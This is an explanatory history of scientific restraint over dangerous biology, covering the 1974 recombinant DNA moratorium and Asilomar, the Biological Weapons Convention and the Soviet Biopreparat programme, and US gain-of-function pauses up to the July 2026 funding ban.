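In 1974, molecular biologists published their worries about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, and put off the experiments. In 1940, by contrast, physicists in the United States had stopped publishing on fission but continued their experiments.

### The experiments that caused alarm

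Many bacteria fight off viruses with restriction enzymes, which cut foreign DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 biologists in California found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves short "sticky ends" that will attach to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut, whatever species it comes from. A researcher can therefore open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, insert a foreign gene and return the ring to a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. They and their colleagues then got bacteria to copy frog DNA.

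Their bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Using it had already caused alarm in 1971, before the easy method existed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Berg to object that such bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists and put off that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Nobody knew how large the risk was, though the available evidence showed no change in cancer rates among the several million people who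 had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40.

Laboratory habits made the worry more reasonable. Many of the newcomers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection.

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a conference in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in *Time*'s *Doomsday*.

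### What the Berg letter covered

Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974, and *Science* printed its letter on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading:

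- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

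The committee disagreed about a third group of experiments, putting animal DNA into bacteria, because there were many such experiments and their apparent risks varied. In its letter, it asked only that researchers weigh these experiments carefully. It sought no limits on other recombinant work or on any study of natural plasmids and viruses. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They had called for restraint on only some experiments, but newspapers reported a call to ban genetic research.

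Everyone seems to have complied with the moratorium. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) describes compliance as universal. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim depends on the memories of people who knew the field well. But a breach would have been hard to hide, because researchers get credit for an experiment only by publishing it.

The choice of signers for the Berg letter helped the moratorium. They included Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method, and Berg, who had already postponed one of his own experiments. In 1939, by contrast, Szilard had failed to win over Joliot-Curie, whose group was the most likely to do the dangerous experiment. Recombinant DNA research was also a small field, and its leaders could reach most of the people able to do the work.

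Suppliers and funders joined in. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes a company that shipped restriction enzymes with a notice against using them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same work. The British public was already nervous, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. The sacrifice was also small, since a scientist who disagreed with the letter had to wait only a few months for a meeting that might end the pause.

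### Asilomar and the containment scheme

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. The participants were 133 molecular biologists (50 of them from outside the United States), 16 journalists and four lawyers.

The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists liable if their experiments injured someone. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on something the next day. They voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people,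 including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement.

Berg later thought that the debate turned when someone suggested ranking the experiments by risk. Participants could then argue about how much protection each experiment needed, instead of whether to allow or stop the research. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, added the idea of biological containment. Besides using physical barriers such as airlocks, scientists would breed bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

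| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None beyond ordinary hosts |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, including most cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | The safest hosts available |
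| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filters, and air pressure below that outside, so that air flows in | Hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested hosts that can grow only in the laboratory |

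A fifth group of experiments was too dangerous for any existing laboratory. It included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The Asilomar conference officially ended the pause but made some work harder. The Berg letter had only urged care with animal DNA. After the conference, anyone who wanted to copy mammalian genes needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, and nobody had finished building the hosts.

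### From strict guidelines to exemptions

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many biologists thought laxer than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened the text in December. Fredrickson then held a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

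The guidelines gave each experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P4 meant the kind of laboratory that handles the deadliest known microbes. EK1 meant *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that is unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK2 meant a version of K-12 so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals. Stronger containment of one kind could partly make up for weaker containment of the other, so a scientist copying random pieces of primate DNA could use either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

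The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Critics wanted more restrictions. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research for a time and then added its own requirements. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of it. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills, with proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium, but none became law.

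The guidelines needed revision within six months of publication, but their drafters had provided no procedure for it. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes a June 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists reviewed the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. Experts on infection considered it very unlikely that anyone could turn the strain into an epidemic germ. But lawyers, environmentalists and the health secretary's staff all wanted a say in the new text, which did not take effect until January 1979.

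After that the rules loosened quickly, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee refused and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. By then local safety committees were doing most of the supervision.

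### Why the guidelines held

Scientists' restraint would probably not have lasted until 1982 on goodwill alone. Fredrickson writes that by 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold", and the chairman of the advisory committee warned him that scientists were close to mutiny.

Funding then replaced goodwill as the main reason to comply. The federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research, so scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and made new ones harder to get for three years. Funding is a weaker explanation for the moratorium itself, because in 1974 the NIH had not yet made grants conditional on following such rules.

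Companies could legally have ignored the guidelines, but few were doing this research at first. Those that entered the field had reasons to comply. The Food and Drug Administration announced that it would approve a recombinant product only if the maker had followed the guidelines, and a company could afford better laboratories than most universities. Berg later noticed that Congress lost interest in banning the technology once it saw that the technology might make money. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that scientists would find it harder to arrange a voluntary pause today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

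### How much time the restraint cost

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation there, so the figure is an informed guess.

The moratorium lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, which is presumably why the National Library of Medicine says it slowed progress only "briefly". Fredrickson, by contrast, calls the whole period an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology". About four and a half years passed between the Berg letter and the first substantial relaxation, but most research continued during that time with extra precautions, so the average delay must have been much shorter. Scientists who worked with tumour viruses or mammalian genes were delayed more than average,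 because they needed scarce laboratories and special hosts.

The rules burdened some researchers more than others, as the work on human insulin shows. A team working with Boyer's company, Genentech, got bacteria to make insulin in 1978. It had built its gene chemically and so avoided the strictest requirements. A rival group from Harvard wanted to use natural human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. It is hard to believe that the rules delayed the Genentech team by three years, since it would then have succeeded without them in 1975, only two years after Boyer and Cohen's first experiments. Berg and Singer say that recombinant products came later than people had predicted in 1975 mainly because the experiments were harder than expected.

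The estimate also depends on what would have happened if Berg and the others had kept quiet. Berg and Singer think their openness helped to prevent restrictive laws. If so, the restraint may have prevented some delay as well as causing some. But the publicity from the letter and the conference also helped to bring on the hearings, lawsuits and bills. *Distillations* reports that when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether speaking out had been a mistake, he said it had been right at the time, but he did not know whether he would make the same choice again.

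### Criticisms of Asilomar

The organisers kept weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because the organisers had only a few days, the safety of the experiments was urgent, and applications to people were speculative. Berg and Baltimore believe the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A wider agenda would certainly have made agreement harder. But the applications were less remote than the organisers thought, since Cline treated his two patients only five years later. In 1982 the NIH committee decided that the guidelines did not need a weapons ban because the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered recombinant DNA, although that treaty had no inspectors.

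A second complaint was that scientists were judging their own work. Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar, and nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH was both paying for the research and regulating it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues who thought other people's experiments were dangerous but their own were safe.

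The NIH answered part of this complaint in December 1978 by adding 14 members to its committee, six of them non-biologists. A former congressman later became the committee's chairman. The rules also turned out to be stricter than necessary, whereas one would expect self-interested scientists to make them too lax. But the scientists had a selfish reason to be strict, since they wanted to keep Congress from regulating them. They never saw evidence that their field was too dangerous to continue, and Grace doubts that anyone can say whether they would have closed it if they had.

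The hazard proved much smaller than many had feared. By 1995, Berg and Singer write, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Walters defends the caution by arguing that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk. This argument is a good defence of the moratorium but a weaker defence of the rules that followed. At Asilomar, two British microbiologists presented evidence that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked members of the plasmid panel which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson conceded in 1979 that the drafters should have consulted more experts on infection.

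The rules also made it harder to find out that they were too strict, because they often restricted the experiments that would have measured the danger. Opponents sued to block the main NIH experiment on the risk, and a court rejected their request only in March 1978. The precautions did improve general laboratory safety, which had been poor. But they would have worked less well against a real epidemic germ than their designers expected, because the weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than previously believed.

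## Biological weapons: a ban on a purpose that leaves research open

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing microbe, or a toxin (a poison that living things make), to harm people, animals or crops. The 1972 treaty that the NIH committee relied on bans these weapons but not research on the microbes. It followed the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

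### The American renunciation of 1969

The US Army began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it could produce several, including anthrax and tularaemia, a bacterial disease that can leave soldiers too ill to fight. President Richard Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. It limited future work to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, and required the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the existing stock. Nixon also renounced toxin weapons in February 1970, and the army destroyed its weapons over the next three years. Part of Fort Detrick, the programme's main laboratory, became a cancer research centre.

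The order still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of microbes where the results were needed to plan a defence. Such an exception is hard to avoid, because vaccine developers need to know what an enemy could spread and how, but this one also gave officials a lawful reason to study weapons. Not everyone obeyed even the plain parts of the order. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which it should have destroyed.

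Nixon said the weapons' effects were unpredictable and might include global epidemics. His advisers also doubted the weapons' military value. Victims fall ill only after days, wind and sunlight can spoil an attack, and the United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Some scientists feared that a successful American programme would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

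Nixon also had political reasons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby. Giving up biological weapons let him answer some of this criticism while sacrificing little. The same order kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides.

The weapons seem to have worked, despite the doubts about their military value. In tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, microbes sprayed from aircraft infected caged monkeys far downwind. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. But the United States seems to have had little need for the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger,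 who signed the order, mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so they may not have thought they were giving up much.

### How the treaty defines a weapon

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons and warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. It dropped this objection in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

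Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Convention does not list forbidden microbes or techniques, and it does not prohibit research.

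The treaty allows a laboratory to grow *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, to test a vaccine, but bans growing the same culture to fill bombs. Quantity helps to tell the two purposes apart, since vaccine tests on animals need very little material and nobody has a peaceful use for hundreds of kilograms of dried spores. But a small quantity doesn't show which purpose a laboratory has, because researchers who test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax must produce the same fine spray that a weapon would.

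This definition has two large advantages. It hardly burdened civilian biology, because it made no peaceful experiment illegal. It also covers technologies nobody had thought of in 1972. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the Convention already applies to gene editing and to pathogens designed with AI if someone uses them for hostile purposes, so diplomats need not amend it after each discovery.

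The disadvantage of banning a purpose is that inspectors cannot see it. According to a teaching text from EUNPDC, a network of European research institutes, a germ bomb and a syringe of vaccine look nothing alike, but the research, production and testing behind them are similar or even identical. Nuclear programmes, by contrast, leave signs that other countries can detect from a distance.

In the late 1990s the CIA built copies of a Soviet bomblet to learn how well it would spread germs. Officials considered the project defensive, but critics replied that the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for defence. The wording supports both readings, because it bans devices "designed" for hostile use. The Soviet bomblet was designed for that, but the CIA did not intend to use its copies. If another country had done this in secret, American officials would probably have suspected a weapons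 programme.

### Biopreparat, the Soviet programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents, greatly expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation making vaccines and other medical products. Leading Soviet biologists had told the government that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, and they also wanted money for a science that the country had neglected. Biopreparat's researchers went on to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a type of experiment that the Berg letter of 1974 had asked scientists everywhere to put off.

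Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, estimated that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, about 60,000. Some of Alibek's other claims are disputed, but physical evidence confirms the programme's industrial scale. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat built a plant with ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each, next to a pesticide factory. By Alibek's account, the plant could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. The Soviet Union kept it ready for wartime and did not run it continuously.

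The first strong public sign of a violation came from a military laboratory that was not part of Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a base in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Russian and American researchers settled the question only in the 1990s, when they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the base.

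Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts admitted nothing. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw its main military laboratories.

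For about 15 years, the Convention failed to expose a Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff. It provides no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can only consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Without inspections, a country also could not prove that it was complying. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and this belief helped them justify theirs.

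### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, like those the Chemical Weapons Convention already provided for chemical plants. By 2001 the draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required members to declare their defence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants. A new international body would have visited declared sites routinely. If enough members agreed, it could also have investigated a suspicious outbreak or a site suspected of weapons work.

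The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said further changes would not make it acceptable. American officials argued that it would not catch violators, because thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories could make a weapon and a country that cheated could leave its secret site undeclared. They also feared that visitors would discover weaknesses in American defences or drug companies' trade secrets. Finally, they objected that countries might use the protocol to demand an end to export controls on biological equipment.

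The protocol's supporters, including most European governments, argued that a country with a large programme would have to lie consistently about many sites and risk a visit to any it declared. Investigators could also have gone to a place like Sverdlovsk while the evidence was fresh. The supporters did not claim that the protocol would uncover every hidden laboratory.

Iraq's experience gives some support to both positions. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much wider powers there than the protocol would have provided, yet for four years Iraq denied having made biological weapons and claimed that its main factory produced animal feed. The inspectors made progress by tracing imports of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspectors with enough time and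 access can therefore expose a large programme by tracking the quantities of materials it imports.

The protocol's short visits would have been a much weaker tool, and the United States was probably right that they could not have verified compliance. But they would have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide, so their limits were a poor reason to have no visits at all.

Several other governments wanted to continue without the United States, but the talks operated by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). That refusal left the treaty with only voluntary transparency. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and defence programmes, but many do not submit them and nobody checks their accuracy.

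### Talks on strengthening the treaty, 2025 and 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022. Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons, and the Security Council rejected its complaint. An *Arms Control Today* article, reposted by Longterm Wiki, lists the dispute among the events that revived interest in verification. Members set up a working group, which has since held negotiations on seven subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the hardest, because some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

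The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, when members had agreed on about half of the text. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The percentage probably overstates how close they were, since no part is binding until they accept the whole and the hardest disputes come last. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions, and American questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the verification passages. The United States has proposed using AI to help verify the treaty, but many details were unresolved when it briefed other delegations in December 2025, according to CBW Events.

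The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the delegates in a video message to agree on the report that week. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) adds that he named the inability to verify compliance as one of the treaty's main gaps. Agreement on the report would not close that gap, because the draft proposes only a new working group to continue discussing verification. The draft would also create one body to follow scientific advances and another to coordinate assistance. Its recommendations would then go to a conference of all members in 2027.

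### Why these weapons seem to be rare

Few governments are under serious suspicion today. In its compliance report, the US State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It assesses that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Since 2021 the United States has also accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

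The charges against China are less definite. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that they concern research with possible military uses, including work on marine toxins. The Washington Times (2025) reports a further charge that China failed to disclose details of past weapons work.

All of these judgements come from one government, which has erred in both directions. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme for years, and in 2003 it described Iraqi mobile germ factories that did not exist. The true number of programmes could therefore be higher or lower than the number suspected.

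If the weapons really are rare, their limited usefulness best explains why the first countries to give them up did so. Britain abandoned its offensive work in the 1950s, when it was building a nuclear arsenal, and the United States stopped more than two years before the treaty existed. But the Soviet Union invested hugely in biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear ones. Limited usefulness also explains little about countries without nuclear weapons, some of which might have welcomed a cheaper way to threaten a stronger enemy.

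Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping the weapons from spreading. The treaty did not restrain the Soviet Union, and nobody knows how many governments would have started programmes without it. But it gave the United States and Britain legal grounds to confront Soviet leaders after Pasechnik defected. It also requires members to ban the weapons under their own laws, which makes it riskier for scientists and companies to help with weapons programmes.

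The evidence for a norm is better, at least in what governments are willing to admit. States display nuclear missiles in parades, but no government today says that it has biological weapons or claims a right to them. The Soviet Union and Iraq both lied about theirs. Secrecy also makes the weapons less useful, because a secret arsenal cannot deter an enemy and an army cannot openly train to use it. The norm and the treaty probably worked mainly by adding these drawbacks to a weapon that many commanders already doubted. Biopreparat shows that the drawbacks were not enough to stop a government that wanted the weapons badly and expected to keep them secret.

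## Enhanced pathogens: pauses and funding bans, 2011 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention allows scientists to make a microbe more dangerous if they have a peaceful purpose, such as learning how epidemics start. Since 2011, the main limits on this work have been a pause that scientists agreed among themselves and conditions that the US government attached to its research grants. In July 2026, the government banned federal funding for seven kinds of research on any pathogen.

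### Why researchers make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, usually by changing its genes. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) points out that most of it does not involve infectious microbes. For example, scientists gave bacteria the ability to make human insulin. The dispute is about a small part of the field. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch described this part as work that helps an organism spread more easily or cause more disease in people, crops or other organisms we care about.

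Defenders say such experiments help scientists anticipate epidemics. If researchers know which genetic changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and start on a vaccine early. Altering a microbe's genes can also show how it causes disease, which helps researchers design vaccines and treatments. A team writing in Think Global Health reviewed about 7,000 papers on adding or removing gene functions and concluded that the technique is fundamental to many medical advances but dangerous if used carelessly on a highly virulent pathogen.

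Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that making bird flu more transmissible was an unnecessary risk even in secure laboratories, according to Harvard Magazine's *Marc Lipsitch says avian flu experiments risk public health* (2014). They preferred safer methods, such as working with parts of the virus that cannot spread. They also doubted that the experiments would improve surveillance, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes and few countries test enough animals to catch a dangerous mutation in time.

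Another worry is misuse, because a list of the changes that make a virus spread is as useful to someone who wants to cause an epidemic as it is to a laboratory watching for one.

### The H5N1 papers and the voluntary pause, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely passes between people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, though doctors had probably missed mild cases. That year two groups with NIH funding reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

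In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods. Officials hoped to give the full text to researchers who needed it, but could not quickly find a workable way to select them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing everything. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send the final paper abroad, and granted it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

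The advisory board saw the papers before publication, as Gregory Breit's committee on fission had in 1940. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers in several countries had read the manuscripts. The board could only give advice, and the United States was not preparing for a war that might have persuaded scientists to accept secrecy.

Publishing the ferret studies has had some practical use. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, laboratories checked the virus for mutations that help it adapt to mammals. Some of these mutations were known from the ferret studies and others from less risky work, so it is hard to say how much the ferret experiments added.

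Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. As with the moratorium before Asilomar, the signers included the people best able to do the experiments. The pause lasted until January 2013 for scientists whose governments had settled their rules, while those with American funding had to wait for the US rules. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two policy documents in February. The pause therefore delayed new experiments by about a year but did not delay the two that had caused the alarm.

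### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Accidents at American government laboratories prompted the next pause. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency admitted shipping a sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the claim that good laboratories could contain an enhanced virus.

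On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause applied to every federal agency, so scientists could not get funding for a blocked project from a different agency. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

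Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientists needed an animal in which to test MERS vaccines and drugs, but the virus does not infect ordinary mice. Adapting it to mice could solve that problem, but could also count as making the virus more harmful to a mammal. The pause covered only three groups of viruses and a narrow set of results, and the government still had to let nearly half the projects continue.

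Scientists disagreed about how much danger the pause was preventing. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated that a laboratory working on such a flu virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would cause one every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the general accident record of high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier gave heavy weight to his laboratory's extra precautions. Too few laboratories did this work for anyone to check either figure against experience. But Fouchier's estimate requires great confidence that several safeguards will never fail together, and the accidents of 2014 gave little reason for that confidence.

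The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found the system's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger. The main weakness of the process was that the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review. By late 2022 the department had reviewed only three projects.

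### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject much more political. Some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where the United States had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. In May 2024, partly in response to these concerns, the White House published a broader review policy. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy required special review for more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and regretted that the public would not learn more about the risky projects.

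The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was unclear whether the older rules still applied until they did so. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) called the result a "biosecurity policy vacuum". The replacement was due in September 2025 and came more than ten months late.

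### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the review policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It denies federal money to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules
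2. disrupting a helpful immune response, or making a vaccine against the agent less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is eradicated or extinct, such as the 1918 influenza virus, which American scientists reconstructed in 2005

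The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", meaning serious harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy or the environment. One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Almost nothing except this second condition narrows the ban. The 2012 policy covered 15 named pathogens and toxins, but the new one has no list and defines biological agents to include any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food or equipment. A mould that rots fruit is therefore an agent, and altering it to grow on another fruit would produce the fifth outcome. Only a judgement about the consequences for society keeps such an experiment out of the ban. Institutions have little practice in making this judgement. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function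 research* notes that they were used to identifying the seven outcomes under older policies, but that the test of societal consequences was new to them when the 2025 order introduced it.

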